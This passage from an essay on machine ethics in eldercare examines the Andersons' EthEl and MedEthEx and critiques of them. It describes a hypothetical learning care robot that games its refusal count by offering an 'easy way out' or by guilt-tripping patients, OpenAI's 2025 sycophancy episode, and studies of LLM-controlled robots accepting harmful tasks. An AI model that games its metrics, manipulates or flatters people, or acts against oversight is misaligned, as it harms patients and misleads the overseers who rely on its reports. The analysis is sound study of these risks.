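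Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, rejected machine ethics. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (2013), he argued that people need machines that are inherently safe and law-abiding, not machines that debate right and wrong. He wanted safety mechanisms that would still work after thousands of generations of self-improvement without human interference, a standard no one-off ethical design could meet. He also complained that most work on machine ethics was purely philosophical, which is unfair to the Andersons, who built systems. But he thought AI that automates a task in a limited domain, such as sorting mail, posed no threat to humanity's existence, and a robot that hands out tablets seems much closer to a mail sorter than to the machines he feared. In an interview with MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, Muehlhauser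 likewise allowed that safety engineering might be enough for relatively limited systems.

### A robot with nothing to maximise

The best defence of the Andersons is that EthEl has no open-ended goal. Omohundro's argument applies to machines that try to increase some quantity, but EthEl only compares a few scores with fixed minimums. More computing power would not help it, because it already finishes that calculation. It also has no reason to avoid being switched off, because it does not predict what would happen to its patients if it were.

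*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a reply to Omohundro from the European research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, extends this defence to machines that do have goals. It argues that a program's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers define, which for a chess program is the game of chess. Robbing a bank to buy a faster processor is not a chess move, so the program cannot consider it, however much computing power it has. Given control of an armed drone, the program might indeed do terrible things, but then the designers would have enlarged the search space themselves.

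This is right about ordinary chess programs, and it is a useful correction to anyone who thinks existing ones are about to commit crimes. It is weaker as a reply to Omohundro, who was talking about sufficiently powerful systems that act in the world. The defence also works less well for care robots than for chess programs. A chess move changes only the board, but a sentence spoken to a patient can frighten, comfort or mislead her, or make her telephone her son, so designers can give a robot just two actions and still not know all their effects.

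The defence also implies that a reminder robot's ethical principle is not what makes it safe in this respect. The robot would be safe because it has no open-ended goal, and the same is true of an alarm clock. The Andersons had offered machine ethics as an answer to fears of dangerous AI, but a robot that could not have become dangerous anyway is poor evidence that machine ethics answers those fears.

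### EthEl with a memory for what works

A small change to EthEl could make the third claim fail. Suppose the designers keep its rule for when to remind a patient and when to notify the overseer, but let the robot vary its wording and learn by trial which wording leads to the fewest recorded refusals. They mean well, since a more polite robot should meet with fewer refusals. The idea is also plausible, as the Nursebot researchers had planned in 2000 for a system that would learn when to issue its reminders.

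Suppose the robot tries three approaches with one resident, a hundred times each. The figures are invented:

| Approach | Takes the tablet | Says "later" | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request: "It's time for your tablet." | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| Guilt: "Your daughter will be so worried." | 88 | 7 | 5 |
| Easy way out: "Or shall we leave it for now?" | 40 | 58 | 2 |

A robot that only counts refusals will settle on the easy way out, which produces the fewest refusals but also the fewest swallowed tablets. The resident now leaves 60 of every 100 doses untaken when the robot asks, up from 30 before the robot began to learn.

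The rule does not correct this. In the earlier example of the Parkinson's tablet, the resident ignored a reminder at 10:00, and EthEl notified the overseer at 12:00. Suppose the designers have decided that only a refusal starts the scores for notifying, reasonably, because "later" doesn't mean "no". The robot reminds her at 10:00, 11:00 and 12:00, and she says "later" each time, so the scores for notifying stay at zero. By 13:00 she has suffered the full harm of the missed dose, and the robot still has not notified the overseer.

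The robot has followed its ethical principle throughout. If the overseer asked why it had not notified her, it could truthfully say that there had been no refusal. That explanation would not help her find the fault, which lies in how the robot learned to get the answers that the principle relies on.

Omohundro described a related problem in his talk. A chess robot whose goal is to maximize its internal count of wins can increase the count without playing. He thought designers could avoid this by stating the goal in terms of what they want to happen in the world. The equivalent here would be to reward the eldercare robot for tablets the resident actually swallows. The robot would then abandon the shortcut and make her feel guilty instead, because guilt gets 88 tablets taken. That would meet the stated goal in a way the designers did not want. The rule would not prevent this, because it counts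 every reminder as the same small violation of autonomy, whatever the robot says.

The designers could then penalise distress, if they found a way to measure it, or allow only wording that a person has approved. The second option is probably better, but it works by restricting what the robot can learn. Stopping the learning after a month would not be enough. The first claim, that the robot's capability is fixed, would be true again, but the robot would keep whatever habit it had acquired by then.

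A simple tally would be enough to run this robot. It isn't superintelligent, and it doesn't resist being switched off, acquire resources or prefer itself to anyone. The critics of machine ethics imagined far more powerful machines than they needed to make this point. The Andersons could fairly reply that they never proposed to reward a robot in this way, and that a rule fixed in advance avoids the problem. That is a good reason for builders to fix a machine's abilities where they can, but it gives no reason to expect the method to work on machines whose abilities aren't fixed.

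### Who is responsible for a machine that changes

If the learning robot harmed the resident, its designers might say they had never told it to offer her an easy way out. In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) considered whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. They were replying to the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who had argued that computers are, or may soon be, moral agents.

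Grodzinsky and her colleagues think of an agent as following a table that determines its behaviour, and they distinguish between tables that the agent cannot modify, can modify, and can modify completely. They also distinguish the user's view of the agent from the designer's. A resident who talks to EthEl may feel that it is making up its mind about her, while its designers know that it is working through a fixed rule. Grodzinsky and her colleagues hold that an agent that cannot modify its table is not a moral agent, and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. In their view, the designer retains strong moral responsibility even when the agent can rewrite the whole table.

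By this standard, the designers of the learning robot would be responsible, since they chose its reward and allowed it to learn. The 2008 paper also assigns responsibility to the people who buy, train and deploy such agents, so a care home that switched on the learning feature would share it.

The same three researchers returned to the subject after the failure of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on 23 March 2016 to pick up human habits of speech from Twitter users. Within 24 hours it was posting racist and anti-Semitic messages. Microsoft shut it down and attributed the messages to a coordinated attack by some users. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) argue in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* that the trouble lay in the nature of software that learns in public. Conventional software has fixed code when it is released, and some people at the firm understand it well enough to trace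 an error to its source. Software that goes on learning changes while it is running, so probably nobody understands it that well.

Microsoft had used filters, studied diverse groups of users and stress-tested its chatbot Tay. Miller and colleagues reply that developers of learning software should expect surprises, and that not knowing how a program will behave is no excuse. This argument does more to assign blame than to help anyone foresee faults. They also advise having people monitor the software closely, especially in its first hours. That may work for one public chatbot. It would be harder with reminder robots in thousands of bedrooms, because the conversations are private and a patient who complies out of guilt may look cooperative in the records.

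In 2011 the three had written that they preferred artificial agents to be "boringly predictable", and that designers should restrict self-modifying code for public safety. EthEl meets this standard very well. The three saw fixed capability as a goal for developers, whereas the Andersons' systems simply had it.

### An update that pleased its users

In April 2025, a mistake similar to the learning robot's occurred in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered people and endorsed what they said to a degree that many found absurd. The company began to withdraw the update within days.

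OpenAI explained the failure the following month in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what pleases them. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model did well in the usual tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model.

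The BBC reported at the time that when one user told ChatGPT they had decided to stop taking medication, it answered, "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey". Users chose which conversations to share, so we can't tell from such reports how common these replies were. OpenAI did confirm the general behaviour and acknowledged that it could raise concerns about mental health and risky behaviour.

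When a patient has stopped taking his tablets, MedEthEx requires its user to establish how much harm may follow and whether the decision is fully autonomous. EthEl keeps reminding him and eventually tells a doctor, which may be overbearing if he has thought the matter through. By contrast, the reported reply from OpenAI's model congratulated the user without addressing harm or autonomy. The training had favoured answers that people liked, and people like approval. No one at OpenAI had decided that autonomy outweighs harm when a person gives up medication.

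The first claim of fixed capability held in a narrow sense. Each version of GPT-4o finished its training before release, and chatting with users does not alter its parameters. But ratings from people using one version helped to train the next. The product's behaviour changed from one week to the next under the same name, so a care home that had tested it in March would have learned little about how it behaved in late April.

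### Permission to change in advance

Medical regulators have had to decide how to handle AI that changes after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a medical device as it stands, and a manufacturer that makes a significant change must normally submit the device for review again. This arrangement suits an infusion pump but is a poor fit for software that its makers could improve every few months with new data.

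In 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to approve changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under the agency's final guidance on such plans for AI, issued in December 2024, the manufacturer must describe the changes it intends to make, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new submission if it follows the plan. Changes outside the plan may need a new review.

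The manufacturer of a reminder robot might propose such a plan, which would let the robot choose among four approved wordings and move reminders by up to half an hour. The manufacturer would promise to release an update only if patients took at least as many tablets as before and complained no more often. The plan would replace the first two claims of fixed capability with weaker ones that are easier to enforce, namely that the robot continues to learn only certain things and that its abilities grow only as far as the plan allows.

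The third claim is harder to replace, because the plan works only if its tests measure the right thing. If the manufacturer measured success by recorded refusals, the update that taught the robot to offer an easy way out would pass. Measuring tablets swallowed would block that update but not the one that used guilt, unless complaints revealed it. A regulator who reads the plan beforehand might notice the wrong measure, a chance that OpenAI's users did not have. But the FDA's rules apply to products intended for a medical purpose, so they did not cover a general chatbot that people talked to about their tablets.

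Testing before release also assumes that a model will behave in use as it did in the test, which is less certain if the model can distinguish testing from use. EthEl can't. Given the same five inputs and the same response from the patient, it will issue the same reminder at the same hour in a test as in use.

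## The assumption that a machine chooses from a short list of actions

EthEl is predictable partly because it has few actions to choose from. It can remind the patient or stay silent, and it can notify the overseer or not. The Andersons' later robot ranked six actions, and MedEthEx offered two answers. The designers wrote these lists in advance, which matters more than how short they are.

A closed list is a set of actions the designers wrote down, from which the machine must choose. Even a hospital telephone menu with four hundred options would be closed if callers could choose only from those options. A machine has an open-ended range of actions if its users, or the machine itself, can come up with actions that nobody wrote down. A robot with only two instructions, "remind her about her tablets" and "do whatever she asks", has an open-ended range because she could ask for anything.

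People could check MedEthEx's answer to every possible case only because the designers had fixed both the cases and the possible answers. A patient ethicist could likewise judge all four hundred options on the telephone menu, but she can't judge in advance what residents will ask a robot to do next year.

The closed list was part of the method, not just a shortcut for demonstrations. In 2014 Anderson and Anderson included "a defined set of ethically significant actions" among the method's requirements, along with an ethical theory, a way of representing cases, and cases with agreed answers. They count an action as ethically significant if it is likely to have more than a trivial ethical impact on the user or the surroundings. The robot uses its principle to find the best action on the list, then carries it out through a series of steps "not in themselves considered ethically significant".

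### Harm in the steps

In the Andersons' 2014 scenario, a resident asks EthEl to fetch a book from a table he can't reach. EthEl gives the request a set of duty scores, finds that no other task would do more good, and fetches the book. It then ranks its actions again.

To bring the man his book, the robot has to cross a dayroom full of frail people. It might brush past a woman with a walking stick or reach across somebody's hot tea. If there are two books on the table, it might take the one that another resident is halfway through. Some of these mistakes would do more harm than leaving the man without his book, but the robot has already applied the principle by the time they can happen. The ten perceptions that the Andersons gave their later robot would not help, because none of them registers a person in the robot's path.

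Delivering a tablet has the same structure, with more at stake. Anderson and Anderson reported in 2010 that Nao could bring a patient her medication. The principle's scores reflect the harm of a missed dose, but not of a dose given to the wrong person. A robot that confused two residents called Mrs Evans could correctly rank delivering the tablet above its other actions, and then give one woman the other's heart drug.

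The Andersons' driving example casts further doubt on the division between actions and steps. In it, a driver starts to brake for a bale of hay with another vehicle close behind. Anderson and Anderson score taking control of the car as +2 for preventing harm to people and −1 for preventing a collision, and leaving the driver in control as −2 for both. These scores seem to make sense only if the car, once in control, drives into the hay instead of braking, because the vehicle behind would still hit it if it braked. Taking control is right almost entirely because of the steering and braking that follow, which the method treats as mere steps.

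The Andersons could reply that ordinary safety engineering takes care of the steps. Sensors can stop a robot before it hits someone, and a barcode can match a tablet to a patient. In Moor's terms, the robot would be an explicit ethical agent when it chose its goals and an implicit one when it carried them out. This division of labour is sensible as long as engineers can foresee how the robot will carry out each goal.

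The assumption that a machine chooses from a short list of actions largely held for Nao. A toddler-sized robot has only a few ways of reminding someone to take a tablet, and it can't lift a walking frame or use a cooker. But the number of possible actions multiplies as a robot gains abilities. If a task has ten steps and the robot can do each in three ways, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways to do the task, and scoring them all on seven duties would take 413,343 scores. When engineers check that a less able robot works, they more or less check the steps as well, so nobody notices that the ethical method left the steps out.

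Designers could move risky steps onto the list of significant actions. This would work for a step such as passing close behind someone's chair, but other steps do harm only in combination. Picking up a walking frame, carrying it across a room and setting it down by a wall are each harmless, but together they may leave its owner stranded.

### What a principle can rank

The Andersons knew that their lists were limited. They wrote in 2010 that their robot chose "among only a few possible options", and they later described the sets of actions in both their eldercare and driving examples as circumscribed. They also thought it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to anticipate every decision a robot might face, and they saw this as a reason to use principles. Engineers had mostly dealt with ethical concerns by forbidding particular behaviours in advance, which the Andersons considered needlessly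 restrictive. They expected a principle to permit "a richer set of behaviors".

Their argument is right about ranking, since the rule compares duty scores and not particular actions. A computer could compare all 4,950 pairs of a hundred actions in a moment, without an ethicist having to judge any of them.

However, the robot would also need 700 scores, one for each action on each of seven duties, and many of them would change during the day. Anderson and Anderson suggest that a system could compute scores from what people entered at the start, sense them from its surroundings, or ask the user. The overseer's five entries are enough for a medication reminder, but the overseer will have entered nothing for a request that nobody foresaw.

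The book scenario already goes beyond a closed list, because EthEl asks residents whether it can help and they choose the tasks. The Andersons say that EthEl scores each new task, but they don't explain how it would score one that its designers had not considered. Suppose the man asks for the walking frame by the window. If the robot takes it for a spare, fetching it might score the same as fetching the book, +1 for doing good and 0 for harm. If the robot realises that the frame belongs to a woman dozing nearby, fetching it might score −2 for harm and −1 for autonomy. The principle would probably lead to a sensible choice in both cases, but the woman's safety depends on whether the robot works out whose frame it is and what would happen if she woke up without it.

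The Andersons considered it significant that their principle selects the best action instead of merely ruling out unacceptable ones. This is an advantage, because a robot that only avoided wrongdoing might never help anybody. But it also makes the contents of the list more important. Selecting the best action gives a good result only if the list contains a good action, whereas a principle that rules actions out can be applied to any single proposal, whoever makes it. If a resident refuses her tablet because yesterday's made her dizzy, a nurse would ask about the dizziness. EthEl can only remind her again, accept her refusal or notify the overseer, whichever is best.

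### Judging a machine by what it aims at

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the MIRI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argue in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that designers of a general-purpose machine cannot check its behaviour action by action. They start with a toaster, move on to a chess computer, and end with a machine that can work in any field.

The designer of a toaster imagines bread going into it and makes sure nothing bad happens to the bread or the kitchen. The purpose of making toast exists only in the designer's mind. If someone puts a cloth in the toaster, it may catch fire, because the designer did not plan for cloth.

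The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not enter a good move for every position because there were far too many positions. Even if they had managed it, Deep Blue would have played no better than they did, and none of them could have beaten Kasparov. They gave up the ability to predict its moves in return for justified confidence that those moves would tend to lead to a win.

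Bostrom and Yudkowsky infer that a machine working across thousands of contexts, some of which no human has met, may have "no local specification of good behavior". Its designers would have to define good behaviour by its consequences, for instance as whatever does not result in harm to humans. The machine would then have to predict those consequences. People could not examine everything it might do, so to verify that it was safe they would need to establish what it was trying to do. Bostrom and Yudkowsky admit that this position is uncomfortable, and compare it to that of an engineer who has no idea how an aeroplane will fly but promises that the design is very safe.

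Deep Blue also shows that a closed list of actions does not make a machine predictable. The rules of chess fix the legal moves in every position, and there are usually only a few dozen. Its programmers still couldn't say which moves were good, because the value of a move depends on what follows. A care robot's list of six actions is also closed, but those actions seem easier to judge because people assume they know what will follow from a reminder.

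Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that engineers must design a machine's ethical thinking itself, which is close to the Andersons' own aim. They regard keeping a robot arm from crushing people as an ordinary engineering problem, no more morally fraught than making a sofa flame-retardant. But they object to relying on such precautions once a machine meets situations that its engineers never imagined.

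Chess is a favourable example for Bostrom and Yudkowsky, though, because winning has an exact definition. "Not harmful to humans" does not, so even a machine that predicted consequences perfectly would need a criterion for which of them counted as harm. The Andersons' duties are at least an attempt to provide one. Verifying a machine's goals is also difficult. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that people can inspect a decision tree but may find it nearly impossible to understand why a complicated neural network reached its answer. The Andersons' rules are as easy to read as a decision tree, but the language models that now handle open-ended requests are neural networks.

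*Machine Ethics and Superintelligence* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009) makes a similar point about the field, using a distinction from the computer scientist Gary Drescher. A situation-action machine follows rules that match responses to circumstances, and it copes badly with anything new. A choice machine assigns values to outcomes and picks the action it expects to lead to the best one. EthEl is somewhere in between, since it has explicit duties but relies on its overseer to predict outcomes. Shulman and colleagues want designers of very powerful machines to move towards choice machines whose values fully reflect those of humanity. This would remove the closed list of actions, but the machine would search for whatever its values rate highly, so an error in those values would be much more dangerous than an error in EthEl's.

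Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, is more sceptical about machine ethics as a whole in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014). He accepts that it may make ethical behaviour more likely in some situations, but argues that it cannot guarantee it because of the nature of ethics, the limited computing power of any agent, and the complexity of the world. He adds that even a complete technical solution would not ensure that intelligent systems are good for society.

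All three of Brundage's reasons apply to the request for the walking frame. People may disagree about how much a robot should trust the man who asks. The robot can't work out every consequence before he loses patience, and it may not know that the sleeping woman gets up suddenly when the telephone rings. A closed list hides these difficulties because the designers deal with them beforehand, for the few actions they have chosen.

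But a guarantee of ethical behaviour is a very high standard, and human nurses don't meet it either. The Andersons claimed only that principles would "help ensure" ethical behaviour, which is compatible with Brundage's view. *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (Cave, Nyrup and colleagues) likewise finds good initial reasons for pursuing the field, along with risks that people need to manage. *A Case for Machine Ethics in Modeling Human-Level Intelligent Agents* (Boyles, 2018) defends machine ethics even for machines as capable as people. Brundage's argument is strongest against letting a robot take open-ended requests on the grounds that it has an ethical principle.

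In *Review of SuperIntelligence*, a response to Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis disputes that ethical behaviour is an especially difficult problem for AI research. Language models give his view some support, because they can discuss the rights and wrongs of almost any request, including the one for the frame, without anyone having listed the requests first. Experiments are needed to show how reliably they apply this knowledge when they control a robot.

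### Robots that take orders in ordinary language

Azeem, Hundt and colleagues tested language models on this kind of request in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, a 2024 preprint that the *International Journal of Social Robotics* published in 2025. In the preprint, they told four chatbots available in December 2023 that a language model was controlling a robot with arms, accurate descriptions of its surroundings, and the ability to talk to people. They gave the chatbots 31 harmful tasks, mixed with ordinary ones such as making coffee. In one version of the test, the chatbots rated only the difficulty of each task, from easy to conceptually impossible. In the other, they also had to say whether the task was acceptable. The researchers ran each version once per chatbot.

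| Chatbot | Harmful tasks rated acceptable | Harmful tasks rated feasible |
|---|---|---|
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 10 | 13 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 | 17 |
| Gemini | 3 | 7 |
| Copilot (GPT-4) | 1 | 4 |

The only harmful task that all four chatbots accepted was moving people's mobility aids into a corner without their permission. Copilot, the most cautious of the four, accepted no other harmful task. Azeem and colleagues regard the task as severely harmful because many wheelchair users say that breaking their wheelchair is like breaking their legs.

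The researchers described most of the tasks as objects to move, appearances to consider or facts to send, without naming the wrong involved. The chatbots did much better when the wrong was named. All four rejected "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. Residents' requests to a robot will mostly describe the steps of a task without naming any wrong, because few people who want to do something wrong announce it, and people who do harm by accident don't know they are doing it.

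The test has several weaknesses as evidence about care robots. No robot moved, and a single run can't show how often a chatbot would give the same answer. The models are now very old. The researchers also count a model as failing if it rates a harmful task as feasible, which seems too strict, since someone can think a theft is feasible without approving of it. Moving frames into a corner isn't always wrong, because care staff may do it to clear a fire exit. The test also gave the chatbots a closed list of answers, "acceptable" or "unacceptable" with a short explanation, when the best response would have been to ask the owners.

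Azeem and colleagues defend a strict standard by comparing robots to aircraft. If a critical part fails in a very small sample of early tests, engineers assume that the aircraft is unsafe until they have found and corrected the fault. On this view, one dangerous failure is enough to judge a model unsafe, and more runs could only have added to the number of failures. This justifies keeping the tested models out of general-purpose robots, but it doesn't show how dangerous today's robots are. Petrova (2025), in *LLM-powered robots are prone to discriminatory and dangerous behavior*, reports that the researchers acknowledge that real robots have components besides the language model. The researchers still consider a robot unsafe if it relies on such a model alone.

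The chatbots correctly stopped more of the harmful tasks when they had to rate acceptability as well as difficulty, which is mildly encouraging for machine ethics. Just having to consider whether a task was permissible seems to have helped, although every chatbot still failed.

What a robot can do to people is open-ended even when its list of skills is closed and every skill on it is harmless, because the robot can combine the skills and apply them to different objects. In SayCan, a system that Azeem and colleagues describe, designers define the actions available to the robot, and a language model chooses among them by estimating how likely each one is to contribute to the task. Asked for an apple, the robot might find an apple, go to the table and place the apple there. With the same skills, it could also find a walking stick, go to the corner and place the stick there.

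Eldercare products on sale or in development in 2026 differ a good deal in how well they fit this assumption. ElliQ, the desk-lamp robot, has no arms, so it cannot move a walking frame, although it can still say something harmful. Figure AI and 1X are developing human-like robots for the home. According to Euronews' *AI powered robots are unsafe for personal use scientists warn* (2025), these would adapt to their users' preferences, for example by suggesting dishes for dinner or setting birthday reminders. In a demonstration by Figure, a person asks for something to eat, and the robot hands over an apple and explains its choice, though no one had told it to fetch an apple. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* states that the systems now entering hospitals and homes run on the same kind of AI as chatbots, not on fixed code. This is probably too sweeping for simpler devices, but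 developers are moving in that direction.

Designers can still restrict such robots deliberately. Azeem and colleagues suggest that if nobody can show a general-purpose robot to be safe, it may be better to test it for a particular setting and a defined set of uses. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025) calls for independent safety certification and says that a language model should not be the only system controlling a robot that gives care. A manufacturer could add a fixed rule that the robot must never move a mobility aid without the owner's permission. That rule would be worth having, but it would not cover the resident's glasses, hearing aid or emergency cord. The manufacturer would have to think of each of these or rely on the model to treat them the same way.

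### Medical advisers that write their own answers

MedEthEx could give only two answers, so it could not suggest a different antibiotic or a talk with a priest first. A language model can make such suggestions, but it can also give advice that no ethicist has reviewed. Researchers who test these models often remove this difference by limiting them to a yes or no answer.

Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025) at the Mayo Clinic wrote 44 cases about patient autonomy for *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, seven of them about refusing treatment. In one, a 79-year-old man with chest pain and a history of heart attacks refuses any intervention from an ambulance crew. He is in distress but knows who and where he is, and the question is whether the crew should take him to hospital. The researchers compared three language models' answers with the majority view of five physicians. ChatGPT (GPT-4o)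 agreed with the physicians on 27 of the 44 cases, Llama 3.1 on 26 and Gemini 1.5 on 22.

The researchers then revised their instructions and questions until they could not reduce the disagreements any further. Agreement rose to 39 cases for ChatGPT, 40 for Llama and 38 for Gemini. In one example, a teacher brings a nine-year-old girl to hospital with a broken elbow that needs surgery, but not urgently. When the researchers asked whether the surgeon could proceed, Gemini's answer was yes, since the operation was in her interest. When they asked instead whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority" to proceed, the answer was no, because her parents had not agreed.

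The new question includes the consideration that Gemini had missed, and a doctor who knew to ask about consent would hardly need the adviser. Mugu and colleagues also measured the improvement on the same 44 cases they had used to improve the models, so we can't tell from the higher figures how the models would do on new cases. The Andersons' test of GenEth at least included some questions from outside its training.

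In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) put 60 short dilemmas to five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model had to answer yes or no and give a reason, three times per case. Pairs of models agreed in 79% of comparisons. The researchers did not define correct answers, so the study cannot show which answers were right, but it does show that a hospital's choice of model would sometimes change the advice. Asking the same model again would also sometimes change it. DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer all three times in only 51 of the 60 cases, whereas MedEthEx always gives the same advice for the same entries.

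Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer one of the dilemmas each time it was asked, and Mitsuyama and colleagues recorded this as a missing response. That was reasonable for their statistics, but an adviser in a hospital can also decline to answer, and sometimes that is the right choice. The dilemmas had a median length of only 18 words, so a careful human adviser might well have asked for more information before saying yes or no.

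Tests with written answers are closer to the way people use these models, but they are harder to mark. In *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) examined models' advice on reproductive ethics in China. They scored how well the written answers complied with norms, gave safe guidance, identified the problem, cited sources, made suggestions and showed empathy. All the models did poorly at citing the norms behind their advice and at expressing empathy. Some contradicted themselves or gave answers that violated basic moral intuitions. Xu and colleagues judge current models unsafe to use alone for counselling.

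MedEthEx was strongest at citing norms, where language models are weak. It could trace every answer to a clause and a precedent because its designers had limited it to two answers. A language model can respond to far more of what a patient says, but the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced its advice.

Marking written answers also requires ethical decisions. *A Human-Centric Pipeline for Aligning Large Language Models with Chinese Medical Ethics* (2026) describes a test with 4,004 ethical case-reasoning questions that require written answers. An answer that fails either of two risk checks scores −1, and only answers that pass both earn marks for quality. This rule resembles the Andersons' autonomy clause, which no amount of benefit can outweigh, but it applies to answers that nobody listed in advance, so the markers still have to recognise which ones are risky.

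*MedConstBench* (2026) tests how much a constitution, a written statement of the principles a model should follow, changes the behaviour of ten models on 400 clinical dilemmas. The same ten models judge the answers, with one left out each time, which makes it practical to mark thousands of them. A panel may correct an occasional mistake by one judge, but it can't correct a mistake that the judges share. For example, a panel of the four chatbots in Hundt and colleagues' study would have unanimously approved the task involving mobility aids.

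## The assumption that a human supervises the machine

If a panel of models approves a harmful request, a person may still notice and stop it. The Andersons relied on people similarly. MedEthEx only gives advice, and EthEl reports a refusal to an overseer once enough is at stake. In their contribution to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), the Andersons say that the blame for a machine's unethical behaviour should ultimately fall on the people who design and build it. But designers are rarely in the room when a resident refuses a tablet, so whoever is there has to catch the mistake.

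### Five human roles

At least five kinds of people have some control over these systems, and each role takes something for granted:

| Role | What the person does | What the role takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Ethicist | Supplies solved cases and checks the learned rule | She thinks of the important cases in time, and somebody tells her when the rule goes wrong |
| Health worker | Acts on MedEthEx's advice or ignores it | She knows the patient well enough to answer the questions, and would reject bad advice that came with a good justification |
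| Doctor | Sets EthEl's harm and benefit figures | He knows what a missed dose will do, and changes the figures when the patient's condition changes |
| Person on call | Answers EthEl's alerts | She is awake and free, understands the alert, and can reach the patient |
| Society | Decides where machines may act | People understand what the machines can do, and can withdraw permission later |

The Andersons use the word "overseer" both for the person who enters the figures and for the person who answers the alerts. One doctor could do both jobs, but the first requires knowing the drug and the second requires being close enough to reach the patient. The doctor who chose the figures may be at home when an alert comes, and the nurse on duty may not know why the doctor rated the harm as considerable. In the scenario that Anderson and Anderson published in 2015, different people do the two jobs.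 A doctor has warned that the resident will soon be in pain, and EthEl goes to find a nurse. A nurse is available, and the story moves on as soon as she has heard the message.

Supervision can fail even when everyone is conscientious. Suppose a doctor rates the harm of missing a blood-pressure tablet as considerable. Six months later the resident has lost weight, and the tablet makes her faint. She refuses it, EthEl notifies the nurse, and the nurse sees an alert about considerable harm and talks her into taking it. The doctor's rating was right when he entered it, and the nurse responded promptly. Only the resident knows what is wrong, and she can't change the settings.

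### Who decides that ethicists disagree?

In 2010 Anderson and Anderson wrote that machines should make no autonomous decisions where ethicists disagree about what is permissible. In their 2015 paper they dropped the word "autonomous" and opposed machines making any decisions where ethicists have no consensus "at present". In the 2019 reply they recommend keeping humans in the loop in such cases, so that a person makes or approves the decision. The 2010 wording would allow an adviser like MedEthEx to comment on a disputed case, but the 2015 wording perhaps would not.

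This rule is sensible, and more cautious than people might expect from researchers who wanted to build ethical machines. But someone has to apply it. Designers can do so in advance by keeping machines away from a whole subject, such as assisted dying. Applying it in advance is harder when a disputed case arises within a subject on which people mostly agree.

Suppose a man has stopped taking his antidepressant several times and regretted it each time. While he is well, he asks the staff to keep pressing him to take it, whatever he says later. He then refuses it, calmly and with reasons. Ethicists disagree about how far such an earlier request should count against a competent person's present wishes. EthEl has nowhere to record the request, so it scores his case like any other refusal of the drug and acts on the scores. To leave the decision to someone else, it would have to recognise that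 the case is disputed, which probably takes more ethical understanding than applying the principle does.

Someone also has to decide how much agreement counts as a consensus. In the test of GenEth, a majority of the five ethicists agreed with the program on each of the 28 questions, and Anderson and Anderson count this as a consensus. If consensus required unanimity, the machine would have to not act on 11 of them.

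Deferring to a person isn't always neutral, either. EthEl does this by notifying the overseer, but whether to notify her may be the question in dispute. If a resident wanted to keep his refusal private, he has lost that privacy once she is notified.

The Andersons' co-authors in the 2019 reply suggest other ways to set limits. Fabio Fossa, a philosopher, considers machines that would freeze whenever a situation called for moral evaluation, but points out that they would no longer work autonomously and would lose much of their appeal. Adam Poulsen, who studies care robots, would let a robot make ethical decisions only in situations its designers have defined in advance, and would always put safety first. His example is a self-driving wheelchair that lets an impatient user take the controls, then takes them back if he is about to hit someone. The wheelchair can do this without a supervisor,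 but only for dangers its sensors can detect.

The roboticist Alan Winfield thinks society should make the decision. If explicit ethical agents ever became practical, he would want a public consultation, followed by stricter regulation than for ordinary robots. In 2019 he knew of only a handful of such agents, all laboratory prototypes.

### Engineers' advice in 2002

Miller, Haigh and Dewing (2002) recommended that care systems rely on a human before the Andersons did. Their paper, *First, Cause No Harm*, was presented at AAAI's eldercare workshop two years before the Andersons presented their first paper on machine ethics. Two of the three worked at Honeywell, which was developing home systems that would use sensors to monitor and help old people. The three advised engineers to begin with minimal automation that would support human caregivers instead of trying to replace them.

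A thermostat can be very simple because a person checks that the temperature setting makes sense and that the furnace works. The more of this checking a machine takes over, the more situations it must recognise correctly. Miller, Haigh and Dewing therefore favoured a system that alerts a caregiver when someone hasn't been moving, over one that diagnoses a heart attack and calls an ambulance. They acknowledged that this makes more work for the caregiver, in return for a system that doesn't have to be as accurate.

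They also insisted on honest reports. If a sensor detects movement in the kitchen at 9:03, the system should not report to a daughter that her mother has got up, because a visitor or the cat might have caused the movement. EthEl's alerts raise a similar problem, because a resident who doesn't answer a reminder may be refusing the medication, asleep, or not wearing her hearing aid.

The paper suggests that human supervision was ordinary engineering advice and not peculiar to machine ethics, though one paper can't establish what most engineers did. The engineers were also more worried about it than the Andersons seem to have been. They thought the worst arrangement might be a system that takes on more responsibility than it can handle, with a caregiver who relies on it and so doesn't notice the problem herself. They wanted the old person to be able to adjust the system but did not expect her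 to make up for its failures.

### One nurse on a night shift

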